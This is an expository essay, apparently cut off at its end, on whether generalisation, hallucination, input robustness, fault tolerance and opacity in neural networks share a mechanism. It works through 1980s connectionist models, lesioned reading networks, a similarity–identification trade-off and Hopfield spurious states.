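# How generalisation, robustness and hallucination are related in neural networks

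## What the terms mean and three versions of the claim

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. These networks read handwriting, label photographs and, in the form of large language models, write text. They are useful mostly because they can give correct answers about things that were never in their training data, but they produce false content just as fluently. Many of them keep working when an engineer removes a part. Hardly anyone can look inside one and explain why it gave a particular output. Some researchers think all of these properties come from a single capacity, so a network that can give correct new answers will inevitably invent false ones too. The strength of this claim depends on how its terms are defined, and authors define them quite differently.

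### Training, and the inputs it leaves out

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic neural network. Its units, or artificial neurons, are arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the program multiplies each activation aⱼ in the previous layer by a weight wᵢⱼ (the strength of the connection), adds the products and a constant bᵢ, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1.

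aᵢ = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training improves them. Each training example pairs an input x with its correct output y, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's own outputs ŷ lie from the correct ones, for instance as the average squared difference over all N examples:

Δ² = (1/N) Σₙ |ŷ(xₙ) − y(xₙ)|²

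The training program uses calculus to find which small change to all the weights would raise the loss fastest, then changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times. Language models are trained the same way, with text as the input and the next word, or piece of a word, as the correct output.

The loss covers only inputs in the training set, so engineers hold back some examples as test data and check the finished network on those. Donner and colleagues warn that a perfect score on the training data usually means a worse score on new data, which is called overfitting. Large modern networks are often an exception.

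Most possible inputs lie outside any training set. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, with different writers in the two sets. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 grey levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. Nearly all of them look like static, but the recognisable sevens alone outnumber the images in any training set anyone could collect. Text corpora are incomplete too. Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that no corpus can hold every sum of two whole numbers.

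Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new example as in between the training examples if some weighted average of them reproduces it. With more than about 100 dimensions this almost never happens. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, it becomes likely only with around 2^(d/2)/d training examples, which is roughly 10¹¹⁵ for d = 784. They also checked the internal codes of a pretrained image network and, keeping 30 of the code's 512 dimensions, found between 0 and 14 per cent of test images in between. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found instead that most test examples did lie among the training examples in the last hidden layer of the networks he studied. He also found that closeness to the training examples predicts accuracy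 better than being in between them does. Either way, practically every input a network receives in use is new, and newness alone can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Something other than the loss must determine what the network does with these inputs.

### Six properties

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data | A digit reader labels a 7 correctly although its writer contributed nothing to the training set |
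| Hallucination | Plausible output that is false or unsupported, presented as if it were known | A chatbot gives a man's birthday as 3 July; he was born in autumn |
| Input robustness | The right output survives noise, alteration or a change of source in the input | An animal classifier still answers "human" when the woman in the picture wears sharp costume nails |
| Fault tolerance | The right output survives damage to units, weights or layers | The digit reader still reads the 7 after an engineer deletes a tenth of its units |
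| Self-repair | Function returns after damage or error without outside correction | The later layers of a network make up for a deleted one |
| Opacity | Difficulty of saying what the parts of a network represent and why it gave an output | One unit responds to some sevens, some ones and a smudge, and nobody can name what these share |

Generalisation and input robustness overlap. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and the employees wrote more neatly. The original plan was to train on the employees' digits and test on the students'. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two, because otherwise the result would have depended on who wrote which set. A network trained only on neat digits that fails on untidy ones has failed both to generalise and to be robust to changes in its input.

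Input robustness and fault tolerance are easier to distinguish, since the first concerns noise in the input and the second concerns damage to the network itself. Researchers study damage by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. "Self-repair" has the least settled meaning of the terms in the table. Some papers use it for compensation inside a damaged network, others for recovery through further training, and others for a language model correcting its own text. A result about one of these provides very little evidence about the other two.

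### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most people would call this a hallucination, though some, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, prefer the word confabulation. It is less clear whether other false outputs count as hallucinations.

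*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, does not count an output as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. If a model repeats a conspiracy theory from its training text, for example, it has copied faithfully and the fault lies in the data. *HalluLens* also excludes errors caused by outdated knowledge. A model with data up to September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which agrees with its training data and became wrong only with the Paris games of 2024.

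Whether a miscalculation counts as a hallucination is more contentious. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues call this a hallucination and blame a poor model, because the network receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and a related model that spells the word out first counts correctly. But the question contained all the letters, so the miscount shows a network handling available information badly. The dispute about generalisation concerns what a network does when information is missing.

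Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. This contradicts the source, so it is an error in a test of summarisation, but it is correct in a test of general knowledge. The paper proposes stating in advance which world the answer should match, how much of that world the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. The same approach works outside language. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) applies the word to programs that predict the next frames of a scene and produce frames that look convincing but don't match reality.

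A rival definition counts any claim that the training data do not support as a hallucination, whether or not it is true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses this definition and accepts that a correct fact can therefore be a hallucination. That may suit a study of how well a model absorbs particular documents, but it is misleading here because it classes a great deal of correct generalisation as hallucination.

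So "unsupported" has to mean that neither the data nor the prompt gives grounds for the output, even by inference. The sum 14159 + 26535 may appear nowhere in the data, but many other sums there support the rule that gives 40694. No such rule gives a stranger's birthday. Still, one blind guess in 365 at a birthday will be right, and that answer is new, correct and unsupported, so it fits the definitions of both generalisation and hallucination. Only the rate of correct answers over many questions can distinguish lucky guesses from generalisation. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and abstention is answering "I don't know". A model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 would be perfectly calibrated about strangers' birthdays, but if it had to name a date, it would nearly always be wrong.

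### Identity, common cause, trade-off

The strongest version is the identity claim, which says that generalisation and hallucination are the same process and that only the facts of the world distinguish them. *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (Wong, 2025) gives a mathematical picture in which both are by-products of filling in a mostly blank table. The two halves of the claim need different evidence. If some signal inside the network differs between true and false new answers, then the facts of the world aren't the only thing that distinguishes them. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signals in language models, which is evidence against the second half as strictly worded. The first half could still be true, since a weather forecaster uses the same method for forecasts that come true and those that don't, and is still right more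 often when confident. To refute it, an experimenter would have to show that the two kinds of answer come from different mechanisms in the network.

The common-cause claim is more cautious. It treats generalisation and hallucination as different outcomes of a shared mechanism, and leaves open whether engineers can control them separately. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue for one such mechanism in language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. The claim would be seriously weakened if one ablation removed correct inferences but left hallucinations untouched, and another did the reverse. A filter that blocked false answers before output would not count against it, because the shared mechanism could still be operating as before.

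According to the trade-off claim, beyond some point a network can't hallucinate less without also generalising less. Evidence against it would be a network that gives fewer false answers and no fewer correct new ones than another of the same size trained on the same data. The data must be the same because more data can improve both. Defenders of the claim also need to say beforehand where the point lies, or they can always reply that a successful network hasn't reached it yet. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Because it can correctly answer sums that nobody stored, it refutes the claim that all possible machines face the trade-off. It doesn't refute the claim about trained networks, since people wrote its rules.

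If two phenomena are identical, they also have a common cause. A common cause doesn't have to create a trade-off, because a later step may be able to separate the true outputs from the false ones. A trade-off can also arise without a common cause. For example, a model made more cautious across the board will withhold some true answers along with the false ones, even if the true and false answers have different causes.

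### When the identity claim is empty

Wong concedes that the slogan is "vacuously true" if both words just mean predictions outside the training set. The two words would then have the same meaning, so no experiment could disprove the slogan. Arguing that the same weights produced both hardly helps, because the same weights also produce a language model's spelling and its French, which are different abilities.

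To make the claim testable, its defenders need to fix a standard of truth before the test, as Liu and colleagues ask. They also need to describe the process in enough detail that it could differ between two outputs, for example in which layers took part or which learned association the network applied.

The choice of comparison matters as much. Comparing correct sums with invented birthdays will probably reveal a difference in process, but a defender of the identity claim can fairly say that these are different tasks. Comparing lucky and unlucky birthday guesses will reveal no difference, and no critic expected one. The informative cases are those in which a network extends something it learned to two new inputs and the result is correct for only one of them. For these cases, the identity claim implies the risky prediction that nothing inside the network will distinguish the two better than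 chance, and that no intervention will affect one without affecting the other.

Even authors sympathetic to the idea do not fully accept it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) grants that imagination and hallucination may have an identical mathematical structure, but does not equate them, because the difference depends on truth, permission and the purpose of the task, none of which its theorems settle. Xu, who thinks hallucination is inevitable in an open-ended world, observes that nothing available during training decides whether a given new output will turn out to be a hallucination or a fact. That seems right about what the data can determine, but a trained network might still carry some trace of how much support each answer had.

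### Robustness and opacity enter separately

Even if the identity claim were true, it would imply nothing about damage or legibility. People who include these in the claim usually rely on a further idea, distributed representation, in which the network codes each item as a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in coding many items. Similar items have overlapping patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others, rightly or wrongly. Losing a few units slightly degrades the coding of every item without erasing any, and no single unit has a meaning on its own. In a related idea, superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions and interfere with one another.

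Each step in this attractive account needs its own evidence. A filing system that keeps three labelled copies of every fact survives the loss of any one copy and is easy to read, but it neither generalises nor invents facts. A calculator generalises to new sums by rules an engineer can read, but may stop working when one wire breaks. Neither is a trained network, but together they show that these properties don't logically have to occur together. Input robustness can also depend on quite local design choices. In Donner and colleagues' cartoon of an animal classifier, the woman with costume nails is classified as a bear when units can only fire or not fire. Graded units register 0.64 for claws and 0.31 for fingers, so the rest of the evidence can still correct the answer. As for opacity, Xu recommends more transparent representations so that people can understand a model's errors, but does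 not expect the errors to go away.

These issues reduce to four questions about any network. What determines its answers to inputs that the training data don't cover: overlap between stored patterns, a learned rule, or a built-in preference for simple answers? Does the same mechanism produce its errors, and if not, what does? Has anyone changed how the network generalises without changing its errors, or the reverse? When the network is damaged, do correct new answers and false ones decline together, or does one kind last longer?

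## Networks of the 1980s that fill gaps and survive damage

These questions are easiest to try on a network small enough to follow by hand. The psychologist James McClelland built one in 1981, and McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described it again in 1986 in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of a two-volume book on such networks. The network covers 27 men in two imaginary gangs, 15 Jets and 12 Sharks. It stores each man's name, gang, age, schooling, marital status and occupation (burglar, bookie or pusher).

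### A memory with a label on every unit

Each man has his own unit, called an instance unit. Other units stand for names and properties, such as Lance, Shark, twenties or divorced, making 68 units in all. Two-way links join each instance unit to the six units for that man's name and properties, so that activity in one raises activity in the other. Inhibitory links run between units that exclude each other, such as single and married, and between the instance units, so that a strongly active unit lowers activity in the units it competes with. The links are copied directly from the table, without a training phase.

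To find a Shark in his twenties, an experimenter switches on the units for Shark and twenties. The instance units of all Sharks and all men in their twenties receive some activation, but only Ken's receives it from both sources. His unit becomes the most active and switches on his name and remaining properties. The network can also find someone from a description that contains a mistake. "A divorced Shark in his forties who works as a bookie" fits nobody, because Karl, the only Shark bookie of that age, is married. But Karl matches three of the four properties and nobody else matches more than two, so his unit still becomes the most active. If the description also wrongly puts him in his thirties, five other Sharks match it better, and the network no longer finds him. McClelland and colleagues call this partial tolerance of errors graceful degradation, and it is a form of input robustness.

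McClelland and colleagues then left out the fact that Lance is a burglar, so the network had no link between Lance and any occupation, and ran the network on Lance. The units for his other properties became active and partly activated the instance units of men who share them. John matches Lance in every respect, and Jim and George differ from Lance only in being divorced. All three are burglars, so together they activated the burglar unit, which was the correct answer for Lance.

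The network's answer about Lance could easily have been wrong. Greg is also a married Jet in his twenties, and the only other married Jets of that age, John and Lance, are burglars. Greg is a pusher, but if somebody deletes the link to his occupation, the network's answer shifts towards burglar. That would be a false memory, produced by the same process as the right answer about Lance.

Greg stayed at school longer than John and Lance, and men who share his schooling have other jobs, so the burglar unit would probably be less active for him than for Lance. An observer could treat that difference as a warning, but in the worst case there is none. Suppose a newcomer called Lenny matches Lance in every recorded property but is really a bookie, and the network has no occupation for either man. It will fill in burglar for both, at exactly the same strength. The identity claim is true for Lance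 and Lenny: one process gives both answers, and the answer for Lenny is false only because he is a bookie. Only the first half of the claim holds for Lance and Greg, because the two answers differ measurably in strength.

McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that they saw no reason why the filled-in answer had to be correct. They claimed only that things alike in the respects we know about are more often alike in the others. So how often the network is right depends on how consistently gang members who share some traits also share others, which is a property of the gangs rather than the network.

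The network can also produce a summary of a group, although nobody stored any facts about groups. Switching on the Jet unit alone makes single, twenties and junior-high schooling the strongest properties, because each is true of nine of the 15 Jets. This is a fair summary of the gang, but no Jet has all three properties, so it would be false as a description of any one member.

At about the same time, McClelland and Rumelhart built a word-reading network that fills gaps in letters. They gave it the non-word YEAD, smudged so that the second letter could be either E or F. The network settled on E because YEAR, HEAD, READ and several other similar words support an E, while no similar word supports an F. It contained no spelling rules and had never stored YEAD. It would have settled on E just as firmly if the letter under the smudge had been an F.

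Every unit in the gang network has a label, and a user could trace the mistake about Greg back to John and Lance. So a network can fill in gaps, and make the errors that come with doing so, without being opaque. It can also have a limited kind of fault tolerance without being opaque. Lance's missing link is a small piece of damage, and the other men's units make up for it without any retraining, which is self-repair in the sense of compensation inside the network. But deleting Lance's instance unit removes everything about Lance at once and hardly changes the summary of the Jets, because each man's record depends on one unit while general knowledge depends on many.

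### A rose and a steak in the same connections

McClelland and colleagues regarded the gang network as a stepping stone to networks with distributed representations, in which no unit belongs to a single item. Their example has four units for the look of a thing and four for its smell, each at +1 or −1. When the look and smell of a rose occur together, a learning rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb changes every connection in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. For a look a and a smell b, the connection from look unit j to smell unit i ends up as

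wᵢⱼ = ¼ bᵢaⱼ

The network learns the look and smell of a steak in the same 16 connections, by adding the steak's products to the rose's. When some look x then appears, the output works out as

output = s(rose, x) × smell of rose + s(steak, x) × smell of steak, where s(a, x) = ¼ Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ

The number s measures the overlap between two looks. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, the looks of the rose and the steak have an overlap of 0, so each brings up exactly its own smell.

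In a larger network of this kind, a rose of an unfamiliar colour overlaps heavily with the stored rose, so it brings up the right smell, a little weaker. A silk rose also brings up the smell of a rose, which is an error because silk roses have no smell. Damage changes the overlap too. If an engineer removes any one of the four look units, the rose brings up its own smell at three-quarters strength, with a quarter of the smell of steak added or subtracted. The answer is still recognisable because all the smell units keep the right sign. In these networks, generalisation, error and fault tolerance have a common cause, which is the overlap between the input and the stored patterns.

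Plain Hebb learning works only for unrelated patterns, but by 1986 researchers had replaced it with rules that can also store related ones, so similar items don't have to corrupt each other. Networks also vary in how opaque they are. In the combined network, half of the connections are exactly zero because the contributions of rose and steak cancel out, and no connection belongs to either memory alone. Someone who knows the stored patterns can still calculate every output, but this is much harder when training also chooses the patterns, as it does for units between the input and the output.

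### Retraining some words to recover others

In 1986, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski damaged a slightly larger network, which Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe in *Deep dyslexia*. It read 20 three-letter words, passing the letters through 20 intermediate units to 30 units that represented features of meaning. When Hinton and Sejnowski removed single intermediate units, only 1.4 per cent of the answers were wrong. Of these wrong answers, 59 per cent were the exact meaning of another word in the set, and that word resembled the right one in spelling or meaning more than chance would predict.

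In a better-known experiment, Hinton and Sejnowski damaged the network, retrained it on 18 of the words, and tested it on the two they had left out. Its performance on these two recovered almost perfectly, according to cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal attempt to repeat the result. The usual explanation is that damage disturbs connections that all the words share, so correcting them for 18 words also moves them back towards the values the other two need. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp proved that distributed storage necessarily leads to this kind of recovery in their network models. Self-repair here means recovery through retraining, so someone has to supply the 18 correct answers.

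The effect was much weaker in the rerun. cybertronai held half of the weights in a network of the same size at zero and retrained the rest, using a different learning method from the original. Over 30 runs, the average share of correct meaning features for the two omitted words rose from 80.5 to 82.5 per cent. Changes in individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 15. The average gain is a little under two standard errors from zero, so on its own it is weak evidence of any recovery. In the one run with full results, the network did not get all 30 features right for either omitted word.

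In one variation on the rerun, retraining for 200 rounds instead of 50 turned the average gain of 2 points into a loss of 5. In another, the experimenter drew the word meanings at random, so that they had no common structure, and the omitted words didn't recover at all. That is what one would expect if recovery depends on overlap. Retraining helps an omitted word when its neighbours need the same corrections, and harms it when they change the shared connections in other ways. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that, when a damaged reading network was retrained, recovery and its spread to untrained words varied considerably with the location of the damage. Surprisingly, retraining on words that were untypical of their category helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical ones.

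### A network that reads "cat" as "dog"

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean". They also make errors based on spelling, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". It wasn't clear why the same patients made two such different kinds of mistake. In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice reproduced the combination by damaging a network, and Plaut and Shallice give a detailed account of it.

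The network learned 40 short words in five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. It had 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 intermediate units and 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "for cooking". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, so that combinations of features could support or suppress each other. The network had about 3,300 connections and needed around 1,000 passes through the word list to learn every meaning.

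Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights. A damaged network rarely reproduces a stored meaning exactly, so they needed a rule for what counts as an answer. They compared the output with each of the 40 stored meanings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best match counted as the answer if it scored above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than the second best. Otherwise they recorded an omission.

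Given CAT, a damaged network might answer "cot" (similar spelling), "dog" (similar meaning), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither). If the errors were random, their mix would match the word list, in which 36 per cent of word pairs have a letter in common, 18 per cent belong to the same category and about 6 per cent do both. All but one type of damage produced errors similar in spelling, in meaning and in both at rates above chance. Damage near the letters led to more spelling errors, and damage near the meanings led to more errors of meaning. Even damage confined to the clean-up system, far from the letters, produced more spelling errors than expected by chance.

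This happens because the network goes from letters to meaning over several rounds. Its first rough pattern of features changes until it settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor, which after training is the meaning of a word. (The Hopfield networks of the next section store their memories in the same way.) CAT and COT start from nearby patterns because their spellings are similar, and "cat" and "dog" have nearby attractors because their meanings are similar. Damage shifts the boundaries between attractors, so the pattern for CAT can settle on a neighbouring word as completely as it would have settled on the right one. This is why the errors are whole words instead of muddles of features. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* found the same mixture of errors when the intact network was given degraded input, and when healthy people read degraded words. In this network, then, input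 robustness and fault tolerance have the same source and fail in the same way.

The outputs that the rule rejected, called omissions, still contained a lot of information. Removing 30 per cent of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units left 35.3 per cent of the answers correct, and 48.3 per cent of the omissions were still closest to the right category, against 20 per cent by chance. Removing all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 40 per cent correct, and 91.7 per cent of the omissions were closest to the right category. A looser rule would have turned some of these omissions into correct answers and others into errors. So how often the network gave false answers depended partly on a threshold that the experimenters had set outside the network.

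The patients differed in whether they could tell that they had made an error. Two were much more confident in their spelling errors than in their errors of meaning, while a third gave equally high confidence ratings to both kinds of error and to correct answers. Copies of the network also differed from one another. One type of damage left the first copy reading 75 per cent of the food words correctly and no more than 34 per cent in any other category. When Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy from different random starting weights, the same damage had no such effect. Every input and output unit was labelled, but nobody could have predicted this difference from the labels.

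These results bear only indirectly on generalisation. Hinton and Shallice deliberately made spelling and meaning independent, so no network could work out the meaning of a new word from its letters. The errors do come from overlap between stored words, but there are no correct answers for new words to compare them with. The results therefore can't show whether such errors and correct generalisation would decline together under damage. Later experiments on language models address that question.

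### Remembering as construction

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported what happened when people in Cambridge read an unfamiliar North American story and retold it later. They dropped some details and changed others to fit their own culture, and after several retellings the altered version became fixed. In *Memory as a Constructive Process*, McClelland explains such findings with distributed storage. Each experience makes small changes to many connections, and other experiences change the same connections, so no experience has a separate record. Remembering means rebuilding a pattern of activity from these shared connections, which can let in details from other experiences. In one experiment, people who had heard "dog" and "bone" in different sentences sometimes recalled the words of both sentences together.

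McClelland's theory is that the brain has two learning systems. A single network that quickly learns that penguins swim and can't fly will start making mistakes about other birds, because the new fact overwrites shared connections. In his theory, the neocortex learns slowly, with strongly overlapping patterns, and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus learns fast and activates only a small fraction of its neurons for each experience, so different experiences mostly use different connections. It later replays them to the neocortex, mixed in with other material, so that the neocortex can learn about penguins without disrupting what it knows about other birds. McClelland acknowledges that the theory has gaps and that not everyone accepts it. If it is roughly right, overlap causes both the transfer and the false memories, but a brain with a second store can reduce the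 confusion without giving up the transfer. This fits the common-cause claim much better than the identity claim.

In a talk in Toronto, Hinton said that the confabulations of language models "are exactly what people do". He argued that networks store weights rather than text, so they generate their answers instead of looking them up, and that human memory works the same way. His example of human confabulation was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks who, in Hinton's view, was making up how they work.

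Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and that the errors aren't alike anyway. People misremember where they put their keys, but outside illnesses such as schizophrenia they rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT had stated that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he had never met a person who would make up such a thing except as a joke. He also pointed out that language models can reproduce long stretches of their training text. The *New York Times* had submitted about a hundred examples of this in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

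Marcus is right that Hinton's inference is incomplete, because storing weights instead of text doesn't by itself make a memory unreliable. The rose and the steak are stored in the same 16 connections and both are recalled perfectly, and the newspaper's articles were reproduced nearly word for word. Errors occur only when stored patterns overlap, the network is damaged, or it is asked about something it never learned.

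Henrietta the chicken is weaker evidence for a difference in mechanism than Marcus suggests. He guesses that the model confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and that would be an overlap error of the sort McClelland describes in people. According to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*, a user had asked ChatGPT to write Marcus's biography and mention his pet, which left a slot to fill, like Lance's missing occupation. Most people asked about a stranger's pet would say they had no idea. That difference is real, but it may lie in whether something checks the answer before it comes out rather than in how the answer arises. Neither Hinton's comparison nor Marcus's anecdote can settle which, because both are based only on outputs.

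### What it costs to treat similar things alike

If overlap helps a network treat similar things alike and also makes it mix them up, it should be possible to quantify the trade-off. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, derives a formula for it. The paper considers a model that stores two items and then receives a third, the probe. In the similarity task, which stands for generalisation, the model must pick the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the two items, and the model must pick that one.

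In the simplest version the model registers two things as similar if they lie within some distance ε of each other, and otherwise registers no similarity at all. Let b be the share of all possible items that lie within ε of a typical item. In the similarity task, the probe is in range of exactly one of the two items with probability 2b(1 − b), and the model then answers correctly. If it is in range of both or neither, the model has to guess and is right half the time. In the identification task the matching item is always in range. The other one is in range too with probability b, and then the model again has to guess. The chances of a correct answer are therefore

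similarity: ½ + b − b²

identification: 1 − ½b

| Share of items in range (b) | Similarity task | Identification task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Widening the range up to half of the space improves similarity judgements but makes identification worse. Beyond half, both get worse. If some regions are more crowded than others, the similarity score drops further, by the variance across the space of b, the fraction of the space within range. Identification also gets worse as more items are held at once. With n items, the chance of correct identification falls roughly as 1/(bn), so when b is one half it drops from 75 per cent for two items to 20 per cent for ten.

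The formula depends on how similarity fades with distance, but not on what the items are. Nurisso and colleagues note that if similarity decays exponentially and the model can compute it with unlimited precision, a steep enough decay brings both scores close to 100 per cent. So the trade-off appears when the model can no longer tell distant items apart, and overlap alone doesn't create it. They also derived formulas for a similarity that declines linearly to zero on a circle of possible items. In this case both scores can reach 81 per cent at once, compared with 75 per cent for the all-or-nothing version.

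A small trained network behaved much as the straight-line version predicts. It had to represent 50 points on a circle with only 10 internal dimensions. Training on similarity judgements at first improved both its similarity and identification scores. Once it reached the predicted boundary, identification kept improving while similarity got worse. In a larger test, Nurisso and colleagues trained an image network on bird photographs to name the species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative. Giving more weight to the kinship task improved the network's kinship judgements but made it worse at naming species.

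This is good evidence for a trade-off, but not quite for the one in the trade-off claim. The damaged reading network shows that failing to tell two stored items apart can cause a false answer, but the mistake about Lenny has a different cause. The network can tell Lance and Lenny apart by name, but it has no information about Lenny's work, so it could still give him the wrong job even with perfect resolution.

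Nurisso and colleagues also limit their theory to representations that don't combine simpler parts by rule, which excludes grammar and arithmetic. This limit matters in one of their own tests, in which they gave three small language models the birth years of two people and asked which person was born closer to a third date. A model that subtracted the dates would answer correctly however far away the third date was. Instead, accuracy fell as that date moved away from both birth years, which suggests that the models were comparing imprecise representations of the dates, with a range of about 70 to 80 years.

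## Memory networks and image generators that produce patterns never stored

Many of the damaged reading network's errors were whole words, because its activity settled into stable patterns called attractors. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simpler memory network that also has attractors, some of which are patterns nobody stored. For decades researchers treated these extra patterns as faults, but a few now see them as an early form of what image generators do when they produce new images.

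### Three stored pictures and eleven others

A Hopfield network has N units, each set to +1 or −1, which can stand for black and white pixels. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sets out the standard rules. Like the network for the rose and the steak, a Hopfield network stores K patterns by Hebb's rule, adding one product to each connection for every pattern m:

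wᵢⱼ = Σₘ pᵢᵐ pⱼᵐ, with wᵢᵢ = 0

To recall a pattern, the network starts from some picture x and updates one unit at a time. Each unit takes the sign of its total input:

xᵢ ← sign(hᵢ), where hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The energy of a picture is

E(x) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Flipping unit i changes the energy by 2xᵢhᵢ. The rule flips a unit only when xᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy, and the network eventually reaches a picture whose energy no single flip can lower.

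For example, a network of 12 pixels in four rows of three could store three pictures, each black except for one white row.

| Row | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C | Never stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | black | black |
| 2 | white | black | black | black |
| 3 | black | white | black | black |
| 4 | black | black | white | black |

Suppose someone turns a black pixel in the top row of picture A white. That pixel's input from the other 11 is +9, so the rule turns it black again. The other pixels already match the sign of their input, so they don't change. The energy drops from −36 to −54, and the network shows input robustness by restoring picture A.

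If the network starts from the all-black picture, the pixels in the top row have an input of +15 and all the others +3, so no pixel changes. The picture is therefore stable, although nobody stored it. Its energy is −36, the same as that of the spoiled picture, but here flipping any single pixel would raise it.

Writing the input in another way explains why this happens:

hᵢ = Σₘ sₘ pᵢᵐ − K xᵢ

Here sₘ is the overlap between the current picture and stored picture m, defined as the number of matching pixels minus the number of mismatches. The first term is a vote among the stored pictures, with better matches counting for more. The spoiled picture A overlaps with A by 10 and with B and C by −2, so A easily wins the vote. The all-black picture overlaps with each of the three by 6, so their votes count equally. Each of the lower rows is white in one picture and black in the other two, and black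 wins the vote at every pixel.

Of the 4,096 possible pictures, 14 are stable: the three stored pictures, their three negatives (with black and white swapped) and eight blends, such as the all-black one. Stable pictures that were never stored are called spurious states.

An observer can tell a blend from a stored picture by its energy, which is −36 instead of −54, but a negative has the same energy as the original. This difference matters for the identity claim. Storing the three negatives instead would have produced the same 66 connections, so nothing in the network distinguishes a true memory from its negative. The same updating process leads to all 14 pictures, and a negative counts as false only because of which pictures were stored.

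### Basins, capacity and missing connections

The starting pictures that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. Some starting pictures can lead to different attractors, depending on the order in which the pixels are updated. An example is the all-black picture with one pixel in the second row turned white. If that pixel is updated first in its row, it turns black again. If one of its two neighbours is updated first, the neighbour turns white as well, and the network ends up at picture A.

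Each additional pattern adds its own vote, and with enough patterns the votes of the wrong ones drown out the right one. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, a tutorial, estimate when this happens for random patterns. If the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes about N to the input of each unit. The others contribute random amounts that add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(KN). To keep the chance of a wrong pixel below one per cent, N has to be about 2.6 times larger than this noise, so

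K < N/2.6², or about 0.15N

Hopfield found roughly the same limit in simulations, and physicists later calculated it to be about 0.14N. Beyond that limit, all the stored patterns become unstable together, because each wrong pixel adds noise to the others.

By the same estimate, deleting a random fraction f of the connections reduces the right pattern's contribution to (1 − f)N and the noise to √((1 − f)KN). Capacity is therefore proportional to the number of connections left. A network of 1,000 units that has lost half of its connections can hold about 75 random patterns instead of 150. If it stored 50, the damage will hardly affect recall, but if it stored 100, it will lose them all.

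Recall worsens gradually as the load rises above capacity. Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, followed memory networks over time instead of looking only at where they stop. Above capacity, a network that starts near a stored pattern can still recall it accurately for a while before drifting away. The pattern's valley has disappeared from the energy landscape, but it leaves a region where the network moves slowly.

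In the 12-pixel network, damage removes the false memory before the true ones. The three stored pictures stay stable even if each pixel loses any four of its 11 connections. The all-black picture, which was never stored, can be lost when a pixel in the second row loses just two, one to a neighbour in that row and one to the top row. That pixel's input becomes slightly negative, so it turns white, its neighbours do the same, and the network settles on picture A. But the false memory may not be lost first if the stored pictures have something in common.

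### When the blend is the right answer

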